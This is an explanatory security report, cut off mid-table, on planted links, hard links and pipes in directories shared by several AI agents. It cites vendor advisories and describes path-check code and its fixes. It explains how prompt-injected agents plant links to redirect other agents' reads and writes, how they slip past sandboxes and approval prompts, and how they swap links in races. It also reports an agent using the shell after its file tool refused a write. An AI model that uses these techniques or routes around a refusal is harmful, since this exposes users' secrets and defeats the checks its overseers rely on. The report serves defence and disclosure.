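# Security of Workspaces Shared by Several AI Agents Against Planted Files, Links and Pipes

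## What is a shared agent workspace, and what can be planted in it?

A shared agent workspace is a directory that two or more AI agents can read and at least one of them can write to. Agents use it to hand one another plans, data, code and drafts. A planted object is a file, link or pipe that somebody has put where another agent or program will open it and misjudge what it is. For example, `report.md` may be a link to a private file outside the directory, a pipe that never delivers any data, or an ordinary text file written to get the next agent to do something its user never asked for. Unix systems have had to deal with planted objects for decades, because many people once worked on one computer. The problem has returned with shared agent workspaces, where the old protections often do not apply.

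### Agents, harnesses and sub-agents

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that acts through tools for reading files, writing files, running commands and so on. The harness is the program that carries out those actions. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as "read `notes.md`". The harness performs it and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The model then writes its next call.

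*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's tool call to a system call, which is a program's request to the operating system for a file or a network connection. Operating systems are designed on the assumption that a program may be hostile, but coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI by default act with the full rights of the user who started them. Of 116 operating system mechanisms that the paper takes from standard textbooks, 65 have no counterpart inside deployed agents, and most of these are protections. A sandbox, which is an enforced limit on the files, programs and network that a process can reach, restricts an agent's rights from outside but sets no boundaries inside the agent.

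OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, the guide to a toolkit for building agents, recommends keeping the harness, including its approvals and records, outside the sandbox where commands run and files change. Developers can put both in one container for a prototype, but then the harness can also reach an object planted for the agent.

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts for part of a task. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits up a question and starts three to five sub-agents in parallel, each with its own context. For large outputs, Anthropic advises having sub-agents store their work somewhere and send the lead agent a short reference to it. Passing all the findings through the lead agent loses details, and every copy uses tokens, the units of text by which providers charge.

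A file is the simplest such place. Duso and Wang (2026), in *Agents are making filesystems cool again*, write that models have learned from code and shell sessions how to search directories and compare files, and that an agent that joins late can inspect the current state. They also warn that an agent with access to the host's file system inherits the machine's authority. Their publisher, 1Password, sells access control and so has a commercial interest in the warning, but Li and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from documentation, source code and experiments.

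Vendors' advice for smooth handoffs between agents can also help an attacker. Cosine's *Sharing Context Between Agents* describes one agent that summarises sales calls in `customer-pain-points.md` and two others that read the file to draft blog posts and emails. It recommends telling the first agent the exact filename and location so that the others can find the file. Anyone else who knows the name and can write to the directory can plant a file, link or pipe there first.

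### Common layouts

The word "shared" covers arrangements that isolate the agents from one another to very different degrees. In the table, a git worktree is an extra working copy of a project, attached to the same version-control repository. A container is a group of processes with its own view of the file system, and a volume is storage that several containers can attach, or mount.

| Layout | What the agents share | What keeps them apart |
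|---|---|---|
| One directory, one user account | Every file the account can reach | Their instructions, plus any sandbox |
| Separate git worktrees | The repository's `.git` directory, and usually the account | Separate copies of the project files |
| Containers that mount one volume | The volume and the host's kernel | Separate views of all other files |
| Virtual machine with a host folder | The folder, which programs on the host open too | Separate kernels for guest and host |
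| Remote tool server with common storage | Whatever the server stores for them | The server's own checks |

The first layout is common because it needs no setup. Claude Code's experimental agent teams use it. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* explains that teammates do not get separate worktrees and tells users to give each teammate a different set of files. This separation depends on the agents following their instructions.

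Worktrees stop honest agents from overwriting each other's edits, which is their purpose according to Anthropic, but they provide weaker isolation than they appear to. Claude Code prevents a session in a worktree from using its file tools to edit the main copy of the project. However, Anthropic says these checks do not track which files a shell command writes, so a `cp` into the main copy passes them, and only the user's permission settings or a sandbox can stop it. If a user tells Claude Code in one worktree not to ask again about a certain shell command, that approval normally applies in all the repository's other worktrees too.

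Agents can also share a workspace without running at the same time. OpenAI's toolkit has an optional memory feature that saves lessons from one run as files in the workspace. A later run can start from those files, so an agent that plants a file may have finished long before the victim starts.

### Files, names and owners

Suppose a researcher agent and a writer agent share the directory `/work/team` on a Linux machine. A few terms describe everything either agent can leave there.

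- A file is a stored sequence of bytes. Example: the researcher's findings, 4,000 bytes of text.
- An inode is the system's record about a file. Debian's *inode(7)*, a manual page, lists its contents, among them the file's type, size, owner, permissions and number of names. Example: inode 8812 describes a regular file with one name.
- A path is the chain of names that leads to a file. Example: `/work/team/findings.md`.
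- A symbolic link is a file system entry that redirects whoever opens it to another path. Example: `latest.md` contains only the text `/work/team/findings.md`.
- A hard link is a second name for the same file, indistinguishable from the first. Example: `final.md` and `findings.md` both lead to inode 8812.
- A named pipe, or FIFO, passes bytes from a writing process to a reading process and stores nothing on disk. Example: the directory listing in O'Reilly's *Named Pipes* shows `mypipe` with the type letter `p` and a size of 0.
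- A user ID, or UID, is the number by which the system records who owns a file and who is asking to open it. Example: a file that the researcher creates under account 1000 belongs to UID 1000.
- Read and write permission decide who may see a file's contents and who may change them. Example: `rw-r-----` lets the owner read and write, lets the owner's group read, and shuts out everyone else.
- A sticky directory is one in which users may delete or rename only their own files, unless they own the directory. Example: in `/tmp`, UID 1001 cannot delete a file that belongs to UID 1000.

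To open `/work/team/findings.md`, the kernel (the core of the operating system) starts at the root directory, looks up `work` there, then `team` inside `work`, then `findings.md` inside `team`. If it finds a symbolic link, it follows the link and continues from its target. It follows at most 40 links, according to Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*. So a link in the middle of a path redirects an agent just as a link at the end does, and the agent sees only the name it asked for.

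Symbolic links are easy to plant. Linux man-pages' *symlink(7)* explains that the target need not exist and that the link's own permission bits are not used in any operation. Only the process that follows the link needs permission to open the target, so an agent that cannot read a file can still leave a link to it for one that can. In the container layout, a path that begins with `/` starts from the root directory of the process that opens it, so a link that leads nowhere in the planter's container may lead to a real file in the reader's. Hard links are more limited, since they cannot refer to directories or cross file systems, but once made they look like any other regular file.

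Deleting or replacing a file requires write permission on its directory, not on the file itself. If `/work/team` is an ordinary directory that both agents can write to, the writer can remove a read-only `findings.md` and leave a link in its place. The system checks permissions by UID, not by agent, so if the researcher and the writer run under one account, each counts as the owner of everything the other creates.

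### Two ways to misuse a name

A check-to-use race is an attack that changes what a name refers to after a program has checked it and before the program uses it. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes one against `binmail`, a Unix program that delivered mail with full administrator rights. Before adding a letter to a mailbox, `binmail` checked that the mailbox was a regular file and not a link, then opened it by name. Between those two steps, an attacker could replace the mailbox with a link to the system's password file, and `binmail` would add the letter to the password file instead.

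In Bishop and Dilger's analysis, such a race is possible only if the program leaves an interval between two steps that depend on the same name and the attacker can change what the name refers to during that interval. Programmers can remove the interval by opening the file once and then working through its file descriptor, a handle that stays with the opened file even if the name later refers to something else. The second condition is harder to remove from a shared workspace, because the workspace exists to let several agents change the directory. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, notes that not every link attack is a race. If a program never checks for links, an attack can succeed with a link planted a week earlier.

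A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else's purpose. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy attributes this to the compiler having one authority from its user and another from its owner, with no way to specify which to use for a given file.

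In a shared workspace, the deputy is whoever opens the planted object: another agent, a harness or a tool server. The planter supplies a name, which is opened with the opener's authority. Planting a link is therefore useful mainly when the opener can do something the planter cannot, for example because it runs under another account, runs in a looser sandbox or has network access. If two agents have exactly the same rights and tools, a link to a private file gives the planter nothing it could not have read directly. Agents in teams that divide up roles seldom have identical rights and tools, since a researcher that reads the open web and a writer that can publish are given different powers by design.

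### Who plants, and who is harmed

Someone who publishes a poisoned repository or download has the least access of any planter. They have no account on the machine and rely on an agent to fetch the material. The format limits what they can plant. Git recreates symbolic links when it copies a repository but does not store hard links or named pipes, while a tar archive can carry all three. Objects that arrive this way usually don't change afterward, so this planter is poorly placed to exploit a race condition.

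An agent hijacked by text it has read is much more dangerous. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, a web page, bug report or file contains text that the model takes for instructions. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the user's request, tool results and file contents all reaching one model, which cannot tell them apart. The attacker can then work inside the workspace with the agent's tools. If these include a shell, the attacker can create objects of any type and swap them at a chosen moment.

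The classic attacker is another local user, who has a separate UID but can write to a directory, such as `/tmp`, that the victim also writes to. Operating system designers wrote their rules against planted links with this attacker in mind.

Finally, an agent may plant something without any outsider's help. It may link to a directory outside the workspace for convenience, and that link affects the next agent that follows it in the same way as a malicious one would. An agent may also look for a way around a refusal. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a write that the file tool refused succeeded when the agent used the shell.

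A planted object often harms others more than the agent that opens it. The agent's user may lose private data, and so may people whose records or passwords are on the machine. Programs that are not agents, such as test runners, backup jobs and the harness itself, can be attacked the same way, and they often have wider rights than any agent. Where a virtual machine shares a folder with its host, the most valuable target is a program on the host that opens the folder. An attacker who already has administrator rights on the machine does not need planted objects.

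### The four harms

Disclosure occurs when an agent follows a link to a private file and reads it. The file's contents enter the model's context and can then appear in a summary, a code commit or a message to an outside service. An agent whose job is to report what it reads will tend to pass the secret on without further prompting.

A link planted at the agreed output name can also make an agent overwrite another file when it saves its results. Tymshare's billing data was overwritten through a plain filename, and a link can do the same while hiding the real destination from the victim. MITRE also notes that attackers can use such races to delete log files, which removes the evidence.

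A planted file can lead to code execution if a program runs it or an agent follows its instructions. A handoff file is one that an agent writes and another agent or tool later obeys or executes, such as a build script or a task list. OpenAI's guide suggests keeping project instructions in workspace files such as `AGENTS.md`, and its memory feature inserts the file `memory_summary.md` into the model's context at the start of a run. An attacker who can write to either file needs no link or pipe, and a file-type check would find nothing wrong. Overwriting a file through a planted link can also lead to code execution if the link points to a script that runs at login.

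A planted named pipe can stall an agent without stealing or changing any data. Opening a named pipe normally waits until some process opens the other end, as Linux man-pages' *fifo(7)* explains, so an agent that tries to read one as an ordinary file may wait indefinitely. One stuck agent can also delay the others. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, the lead agent waited for each set of sub-agents to finish before continuing, so a single slow sub-agent could block all the rest.

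## How does a planted link redirect another agent's reads and writes?

A planted symbolic link redirects an agent's reads and writes when the agent's tools check a file by its name and the kernel then acts on the link's target. The victim agent triggers this by reading or editing a workspace file as part of its normal task.

### A redirected write, step by step

In the earlier `/work/team` example, suppose a web page has hijacked the researcher. The researcher's commands run in a sandbox that permits writing only inside the workspace, but the writer's harness runs outside any sandbox, with all the rights of the user who started it.

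1. The researcher creates a link at `/work/team/style.json`. Its target is the user's shell startup file, a script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. The sandbox allows this because the link itself lies inside the workspace.
2. The lead agent asks the writer to add a setting to `style.json`, and the writer's model sends its harness an edit request for that path.
3. The harness checks that the path begins with `/work/team/` and accepts it. If it asks the user for approval, the prompt displays the same harmless name.
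4. The harness asks the kernel to open the path. The kernel finds the link, follows it, and checks whether this user may write to the startup file. The user owns that file, so the answer is yes.
5. The new text goes into the startup file. `style.json` is still a link.

The fault is in step 3, where the harness compared names, and not in the kernel. If the harness had first resolved the link to its real destination, it would have found a path outside the workspace. An attacker may be able to defeat this check too by swapping the link afterwards.

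The writing agent is unlikely to notice the redirect. If it rereads `style.json` to verify its edit, the kernel follows the link again and returns the text the agent expects. The change also doesn't appear in `git status`, because the changed file lies outside the project, as The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) points out.

A link to a directory can redirect many files. If `drafts` is a link to a directory elsewhere, every file the writer saves under `drafts/` goes to that directory, including files that did not exist when the planter made the link.

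### A redirected read

A read follows the same steps, but data comes out of the link's target instead of going into it. The planter makes `sources.txt` a link to a private file, the writer opens it to prepare a summary, and the kernel returns the private file's contents. The harness then adds them to the model's context as if they were the researcher's notes.

The cloud security company Wiz demonstrated a redirected read on Augment, a coding assistant, in *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026. The researchers put a link named `config.json` in a project and pointed it at a file of fake Amazon cloud credentials in the user's home directory. They then asked Augment about Amazon keys in the project. Augment followed the link without asking permission and replied that the project contained a hardcoded key, exposing a secret stored outside the project.

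Links can also let an agent open files that a user has explicitly forbidden. Claude Code lets users list such files, but versions before 1.0.120 ignored links when they checked the list, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), an entry in a database of software flaws. Claude Code could therefore open a forbidden file through a link. Four months later, GCVE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) described almost the same flaw in versions before 2.1.7. Both flaws have been fixed, but neither record explains why a second fix was necessary.

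### GhostApproval

In its main experiment, which concerned writes, Wiz built a repository containing a link named `project_settings.json`. In one version the link pointed to the file listing the keys allowed to log in to the machine remotely, and in another to the shell startup file. The README contained an instruction for the assistant to add a certain line to the project settings. If a user cloned the repository and asked the assistant to set it up, the assistant would write the attacker's line into whichever file the link pointed to.

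All six assistants that Wiz tested followed the link. They differed in what they showed the user and when.

| Assistant | What the user saw | Vendor's position on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button, after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Claude Code | A prompt with only the link's name | Rejected the report, but current versions warn |
| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |
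| Cursor | A preview of the edit with only the link's name | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with only the link's path | Fixed |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons, after the write | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |

In Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity, the user could stop the write, but only if they suspected that the displayed name was misleading. Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file before offering to reverse the change, and by then an attacker might already have logged in. Augment gave users no chance to intervene.

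Several of the models recognised the danger. Claude Code identified `project_settings.json` in its reasoning as a shell configuration file, but the confirmation prompt showed only the name `project_settings.json`. Amazon Q also identified the link in its reasoning, and Augment told the user in the chat what the file really was, but both wrote through the link. The harness therefore needs its own check, even if the model can recognise a planted link.

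The vendors disagreed about who was responsible for this. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) calls the Amazon Q flaw a missing validation of links and offers no workaround other than updating. Anthropic replied that the case fell outside its threat model, because the user had chosen to trust the directory at the start of the session and had then approved the edit. Wiz counters that approval means little if the prompt hides what the user is approving. Wiz does not claim to have settled the question, but its objection is stronger, because the purpose of the prompt is to let a person judge the write.

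It is also unclear when Anthropic fixed the problem. Anthropic told Wiz that a link warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz sent its report, but Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Neither company explains the discrepancy. They agree that current versions warn about links, and Wiz found that versions from 2.1.173 onward resolve links before asking about a write to a sensitive file.

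That repair may cover only the command-line tool. The journalist 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, reported on 17 November that a security researcher had found the old behaviour in Claude Code's extension for the editor Visual Studio Code, which has more than 30 million installations. In the researcher's test, Claude Code asked to write `test.txt` in `./helpdocs`, and the prompt did not show that `helpdocs` was a link leading out of the workspace. The researcher says version 2.1.322 still has the problem.

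By the researcher's account, Anthropic answered that the approval prompt itself is the safeguard and that the details displayed in it are not part of the security control. The researcher asks why the extension then requests approval for links that lead outside the workspace. Until a fix arrives, the researcher advises users to run `realpath`, a command that prints a path's real destination, before approving anything. This works if the link stays the same, but in a shared workspace another agent could change it between the user's check and the write.

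Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) independently reported the same flaw in May 2026, two months before GhostApproval, in six command-line agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Grok Build and OpenAI's Codex. In its attack, the user approved an ordinary file copy whose destination was a link to the agent's own configuration. The copied settings then ran the attacker's code at the next restart.

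Wiz and Adversa AI have a reason to stress the danger because both sell protection against such attacks, but the fixes from Amazon, Google and Cursor confirm that the flaw was real. In July, The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used GhostApproval in a real attack.

### An earlier survey of eight agents

The pattern was visible in *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) before either company named it. The study analysed eight widely used coding agents, which it anonymised because the vendors were still dealing with the researchers' reports. The researchers tried reads and writes inside and outside the workspace, specifying each location by an absolute path, by a relative path and through a symbolic link, and recorded whether the agent went ahead, asked for approval or refused.

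The paper reports that every agent except A8 mishandled links to places outside the workspace. However, the test has no result for A6, which had no file tools and used the terminal instead, so six of the seven agents with file tools failed.

Two of the six agents, A1 and A2, applied a stricter rule to writes outside the workspace when the path named the location directly than when a link led there. They enforced the boundary on the path as written, when they should have enforced it on the file's actual location.

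Reads had weaker protection than writes. Three agents read files outside the workspace without approval, even when the path explicitly pointed there, while only one wrote there without approval. An attacker who has hijacked one of those three agents does not need a link to read private files. A link still helps against an agent that nobody has hijacked, because that agent would not otherwise try to read them.

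*Takedown* offers less evidence about what an attacker could achieve with links in practice. Lee and colleagues suggest combining them with hostile filenames, which some agents automatically load into the model's context as part of a directory listing. A malicious third-party module could supply both the link and the instruction to use it. But the three complete attacks they describe in detail relied on other weaknesses.

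Later fixes have made many of these results out of date. Wiz's findings no longer apply to current versions of Amazon Q, Cursor, Antigravity or the Claude Code command-line tool. Augment and Windsurf had not released fixes when Wiz published. The *Takedown* count covers products as they stood in 2025 and does not name the agents, so readers cannot match its failures to particular fixes. The technique is still a useful test case, and *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) attacks stronger defences with methods that include a settings file that is really a link.

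### One process makes the link, another follows it

In GhostApproval, the link came from a stranger's repository. A flaw in Claude Code more closely resembles the two-agent case, because one process created the link and another, with broader permissions, followed it. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's April 2026 advisory.

Claude Code ran shell commands in a sandbox, while the application itself ran outside it. A sandboxed command could not write to files outside the workspace, but it could create a link inside the workspace that pointed outside. When the application later wrote to a path that passed through this link, it changed a file outside the workspace without asking the user. According to the advisory, neither process could have done this alone.

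The sandbox restricted where a command could write, but it allowed a link to an outside file because the link itself is just a short piece of text stored in a permitted place. The application wrote only to paths inside the workspace, but it did not check whether those paths led to files outside it. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, since the command supplied a name and the application opened it with greater authority. The damage would have been prevented if either the sandbox had blocked links that lead outside or the application had checked the real destination before writing.

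The attacker first had to get hostile text into Claude Code's context so that the model would run the command that created the link. The flaw scores 10.0 out of 10 on version 3 of the standard severity scale but 7.7 on version 4, where the assessment takes such preconditions into account. MITRE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, lists no known exploitation as of April. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.64.

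OpenAI recommends the arrangement behind this flaw, in which the harness runs outside the sandbox. The harness has broad permissions and regularly opens files in a directory that a sandboxed process can rearrange, so it must treat every name in that directory as untrusted.

Cursor had a similar division, and Ravia (2026), who leads the research group at the security company Cato Networks, showed in *DuneSlide* that one hijacked agent could exploit both sides of it. An attacker planted instructions in a web search result or an outside tool's output, and these led Cursor's agent to create a link in the project and then write through it with the file tool. The attack needed no malicious repository, only an ordinary user request that brought in the poisoned text.

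Cursor tried to resolve links before writing. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), when it could not determine a link's destination, it used the link's own path inside the workspace and wrote without approval. An attacker could deliberately cause this failure and replace the helper program that enforced the sandbox, so that later commands ran unconfined. Cursor initially rejected the report but reopened it after Cato escalated it, and version 3.0 contains the fix. Wiz cites the same CVE number for its own Cursor finding, although in Wiz's test the user saw a preview and clicked Accept.

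According to an advisory in GitLab's database, a malicious repository could combine links with Claude Code's handling of Git worktrees to overwrite files in the user's home directory and run code outside the sandbox. Anthropic has fixed this flaw.

Release notes on GitHub record a separate bug on Windows. When the program removed a worktree that contained a link to a directory, it deleted files outside the worktree. This could happen without an attacker or a bad decision by a model, for example if an agent had made the link for convenience. Links can therefore redirect deletion as well as reading and writing.

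### From one agent to several

Wiz, Adversa AI, and Lee and colleagues each tested one agent at a time, usually in a workspace that an outsider had prepared. The basic mechanism is the same for teams of agents, since a link leads to the same place whoever made it. *TOMOYO Linux* (2026), which describes an access control system for Linux, notes that a link attack can succeed only if the attacker has permission to create links in the directory concerned. In a shared workspace, every agent with write access normally has that permission. Linux has a rule against following other users' links in certain directories, but the rule compares user IDs, so it cannot distinguish agents that share an account.

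A hijacked agent is also better placed to plant a link than the author of a repository, who must choose the link's target in advance for a machine they have probably never seen. An agent inside the workspace can look at the machine's directories, learn which filename the next agent will use, and create the link just before the handoff. It may also be able to disguise an old link. In the Visual Studio Code case, 송 reports the researcher's warning that some permission settings let the extension rename files in the workspace without approval, so a link the user had learned to recognise could reappear under an unfamiliar name.

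This weakens the argument that the user accepted the risk by trusting the directory. A user can in principle inspect a repository before starting a session, but that inspection would miss a link that one agent creates for another an hour later.

An attacker depends less on planted instructions when the agents work as a team. Wiz's README got the assistant to edit a particular file and supplied the text to insert. In a team, the writer already intends to save its work under the agreed name, so the attacker doesn't have to prompt the edit. If the attacker does not control the text, the redirected write can destroy or corrupt the target but probably cannot run code of the attacker's choosing. A hijacked researcher may be able to control the text too, by putting it in findings that the writer copies.

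Some of the repairs work less well for teams of agents. A prompt that shows the link's true destination helps only if a person reads it, and agents in a team often work unattended for long periods. Adversa AI warns that agents on automated build servers commonly approve their own tool calls, so its attack could run there without a click. For unattended agents, the harness itself has to refuse the write.

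The danger can also be smaller than the single-agent results suggest. An attacker gains nothing from a link if the attacking agent and the victim have identical rights, and gains little if the victim runs in a container with no private files outside the shared volume. None of the tests put two agents in one workspace, so they don't measure how often an agent in a working team would follow a link planted by another agent.

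## Why do path checks in agents' file tools miss planted links?

Path checks miss planted links because they examine a path rather than the file that is eventually opened. After the tool approves a path, the kernel follows it from the beginning. This can lead to a different file if the tool interpreted the path incorrectly or if another process changed where it leads after the check.

Path confinement is the rule that an agent's file operations must stay inside a given directory. Each check below catches something that the simpler checks before it miss, but a different planted object defeats each one.

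### Comparing text

```
if path begins with "/work/team":
    open(path)
```

This check accepts `/work/team-private/keys.txt`, which begins with the right characters but lies in a neighbouring directory.

Anthropic's reference Filesystem server uses MCP, the protocol by which agents call external tools. It should let an agent open files only in directories that the user has listed, but it tested this by checking whether the file's path began with the text of a listed directory's path. In *EscapeRoute*, Beber listed `/private/tmp/allow_dir` and found that Claude could also open `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials` (CVE-2025-53110). The server removed any `..`, which means "go up one directory", before it compared the text, so a path could not use `..` to get outside a listed directory.

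Requiring a slash after the directory's name would have excluded the neighbour, but it would not have stopped a link inside the permitted directory, such as `style.json` in the earlier example.

A text check also fails if the check and the tool read the text differently. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, some checks let through absolute paths with an `@` in front, according to GitLab's *GHSA-27cr-4p5m-74rj* (2026). (Codes that begin with GHSA are GitHub's numbers for security advisories.)

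### Resolving the path once

```
real = resolve(path)
if real is inside /work/team:
    open(real)
```

To resolve a path is to follow every link in it and return the final destination. This catches an ordinary link to a private file. The MCP server had such a check, but a mistake in its error handling cancelled the result. This second flaw is CVE-2025-53109. In simplified form, the code did this:

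```
try:
    real = resolve(path)
    if real is outside the workspace: raise "access denied"
    return real
if anything above raised an error:
    if parent(path) is inside the workspace: return path
```

The last two lines are for new files, which `resolve` cannot find. But "access denied" was also an error, so a refusal led to those lines too. They checked the directory containing the link and, because that directory was allowed, returned the link's own path. The server then opened the link.

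Beber used a low-privilege account to plant a link to `sudoers`, the file that lists who may act as administrator. Claude, running for a more privileged user, read the file through the link. In another test, Beber had Claude write a startup entry through a link on a Mac, and the entry launched Calculator at the next login. Anthropic fixed both flaws in version 2025.7.1 on 1 July 2025, three months after Beber reported them.

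Beber planted the `sudoers` link in a neighbouring directory that passed the text check. In a shared workspace, an attacker could plant the link in the permitted directory itself.

### Targets that do not exist yet

```
if path exists:
    real = resolve(path)
else:
    real = resolve(parent(path)) + "/" + last name in path
if real is inside /work/team:
    write to path
```

Agents have to create files, so a file tool must be able to approve a path that does not exist yet, usually by checking the parent directory instead. A dangling link, here one that points to a nonexistent file outside the workspace, defeats this check. When the tool checks whether the path exists, the kernel follows the link, finds no file and reports that the path does not exist. The tool therefore treats the link as an unused name and approves the write. The kernel then follows the link again and creates the file outside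 the workspace.

A new file can do as much harm as a changed one. Beber's startup entry appears to have been a new file. If so, the MCP server's rule for new files would have allowed it even without the error-handling bug.

To close this gap, the tool has to read the link itself, trace its target as far as existing directories allow, and refuse if the target is outside the workspace or still unknown. In the flaw that Ravia found, Cursor's code did the opposite.

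### Counting hard links

```
real = resolve(path)
if real is inside /work/team and link_count(real) == 1:
    open(real)
```

A hard link has no target to resolve. If `/work/team/notes.md` is a second name for a private file in the user's home directory, resolving that path returns it unchanged. The only trace is the link count in the file's inode, which records how many names the file has, so the tool can refuse any file with more than one name.

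A file's link count is not a reliable sign of a planted link. Some package managers use hard links to save disk space, so refusing every file with more than one link blocks harmless files. The rule can also miss a planted link, because many editors save a file by writing a new one and moving it over the old name. If the private file's owner does this after the link is planted, the old version keeps only its name in the workspace. Its link count falls to one, and an agent can read the old contents. OpenClaw's developers tell users to treat the refusal of hard links as an extra layer of defence, not as authorization.

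### Swapping a directory after the check

```
real = resolve(path)
if real is inside /work/team and link_count(real) == 1:
    # another agent replaces a directory with a link here
    open(real)
```

`resolve` returns text, and the kernel looks up every name in that text again when the tool opens the file. Suppose the writer saves `drafts/plan.md`. `drafts` is an ordinary directory during the check, but the researcher then renames it and puts a link called `drafts` in its place, so the write goes wherever the link leads. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, describes the same race in programs that use the link-resolving function of the Go programming language, and concludes that cleaning up paths is not enough when an attacker can change part of the file system.

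The interval between check and use may be very short, but a second agent in the directory makes it practical to exploit, because that agent can run commands while the first agent's file tool is still working. A lone agent usually waits for its tool to finish before doing anything else, although a program it started earlier could still be running.

The second agent can start a program that keeps swapping the directory and the link until one swap lands at the right time, so its model does not have to react within that interval. Most failed attempts do the attacker little harm, because the victim's tool either opens the correct file or reports an error, and after an error the victim may well try again. Agents that work together also read and write the same files many times, and each operation gives the attacker another chance.

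These problems affect more than one product. GCVE's *CWE-62* records that in March 2026 the developers of ZeptoClaw, a personal AI assistant, fixed three flaws together, involving dangling links, hard links and a race between checking a path and using it. They rated hard links the least likely of the three to cause trouble.

### OpenClaw's repairs from February to April 2026

OpenClaw's advisories show how hard it is to apply even a well-understood check everywhere. OpenClaw has a mode that confines the file tools to the workspace, but it is off by default, so several of the flaws in the advisories mattered mainly to users who had turned it on.

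Version 2026.2.25 fixed two flaws. The functions that read and write an agent's standing files, such as `AGENTS.md`, used to follow links out of the workspace. According to Averlon's *GHSA-fgvx-58p6-gjwc*, they now resolve the real path and refuse a target outside the workspace, but still accept links that stay inside. The file tools also used to accept hard links to outside files. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25512* (2026), they now refuse these for reads, writes, edits and patches.

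Dangling links could still get past the checks. OSV's *GHSA-mgrq-9f93-wpp5* (2026) describes how the first write through such a link could create a file outside the workspace, and OSV's *GHSA-qcc4-p59m-p54m* (2026) describes a similar gap in the checks on sandboxed agents. Version 2026.2.26 fixed both. For sandboxed agents, it resolves a link's target through any existing directories and rejects the link if the result is outside the workspace. One researcher, credited as tdjackey, reported all four flaws.

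The next advisory described a race in which a process could redirect a write by changing a link after OpenClaw had resolved the path. OpenClaw checked the location again at the end, but by then it might have created a file outside the workspace or emptied an existing one. Endor Labs' *GHSA-x82f-27x3-q89c* describes the fix in version 2026.3.1. OpenClaw now opens an existing file without emptying it and confirms which file it has opened before removing the old contents. It creates a new file only if the name is free, and if it detects a race, it deletes anything it created outside the workspace.

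Writes for sandboxed agents went through other code, which saved the text in a temporary file and then moved that file into place. Two advisories of 13 March describe a gap in each step. GitLab's *GHSA-mj4p-rc52-m843* (2026) reports that the code did not tie the temporary file's creation to a verified parent directory, so the file could land in the wrong one. GCVE's *GHSA-XVX8-77M6-GWG6* (2026) reports that the final move also used an ordinary path after the last check. The developers had already protected deletion, renaming and directory creation against path swaps, but not this move. The damage was limited because the misdirected file would still have landed within the container's own view of the file system. Version 2026.3.11 fixed both gaps.

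A much simpler flaw came to light on 26 March. February's repair covered the functions that get and set an agent's standing files. GitLab's *GHSA-7xr2-q9vf-x4r5* (2026) reports that two other functions in the same source file, which create and update agents, still added text to `IDENTITY.md` without checking for links. An attacker who could plant a link at that path could add text to files elsewhere on the system without having to win a race.

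Version 2026.3.31 then fixed two more races. Until then, the patch tool checked a path and only afterwards deleted something or created a directory there, according to OSV's *GHSA-rm5c-4rmf-vvhw* (2026). Reads from a remote sandbox had the same fault, which Averlon's *GHSA-9p3r-hh9g-5cmg* lists as critical.

In April, OpenClaw 2026.4.22 fixed reads and writes for OpenShell, one of the sandboxes it can use. For reads, according to OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026), OpenClaw now opens the file first, refusing links where the system allows it, and checks the opened file before returning any data. For writes, Corgea reports that OpenClaw now refuses links both along the path and at its end.

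Researchers reported these flaws, and the advisories do not describe real attacks. The long list may partly reflect how openly the project works, since a closed product can have similar flaws that nobody publishes. But several later advisories concern functions that earlier fixes had not covered. The developers created a separate code library called `fs-safe`, which Ecosyste.ms (2026) dates to 5 May, the day after OSV published the advisory on OpenShell reads. OpenClaw presents the library as a way to give every function the same protection without rewriting the code each time.

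### Opening first and checking afterwards

Stricter path checks can still be bypassed until the tool stops looking up the full path again. Instead, it opens the workspace directory once, walks down from there one name at a time, and works only with the files and directories it has opened.

```
dir = open("/work/team")
for each directory name in path:
    dir = open_inside(dir, name), refusing links and ".."
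file = open_inside(dir, last name), refusing links
if file is not a regular file, or has more than one name: refuse
read or write file
```

In the earlier example of the writer's `drafts/plan.md`, if the researcher replaces `drafts` with a link before the tool reaches it, the tool refuses to follow the link. If the researcher replaces it afterwards, the swap has no effect because the tool already has a file descriptor for the original directory. The researcher could still move the original directory, and the tool would then write the file in the new location, but only somewhere the researcher is already allowed to create files.

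The tool should empty a file only after the checks. A program can ask the kernel to empty a file as it opens it, but if the file is a hard link to something private, the contents are gone before the tool can count the file's names. Deleting and renaming need a slightly different method because they act on names rather than open files. The tool gives the kernel the open parent directory and a single name inside it. If that name is a link, the kernel removes the link and leaves its target alone.

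Programmers can build the walk themselves or use a ready-made version. The options differ in what they let through.

| Option | What it refuses | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| `O_NOFOLLOW` | A link as the last name in the path | Links earlier in the path, hard links |
| `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Any path that leaves the directory at any step | Links that stay inside, mounted directories, hard links |
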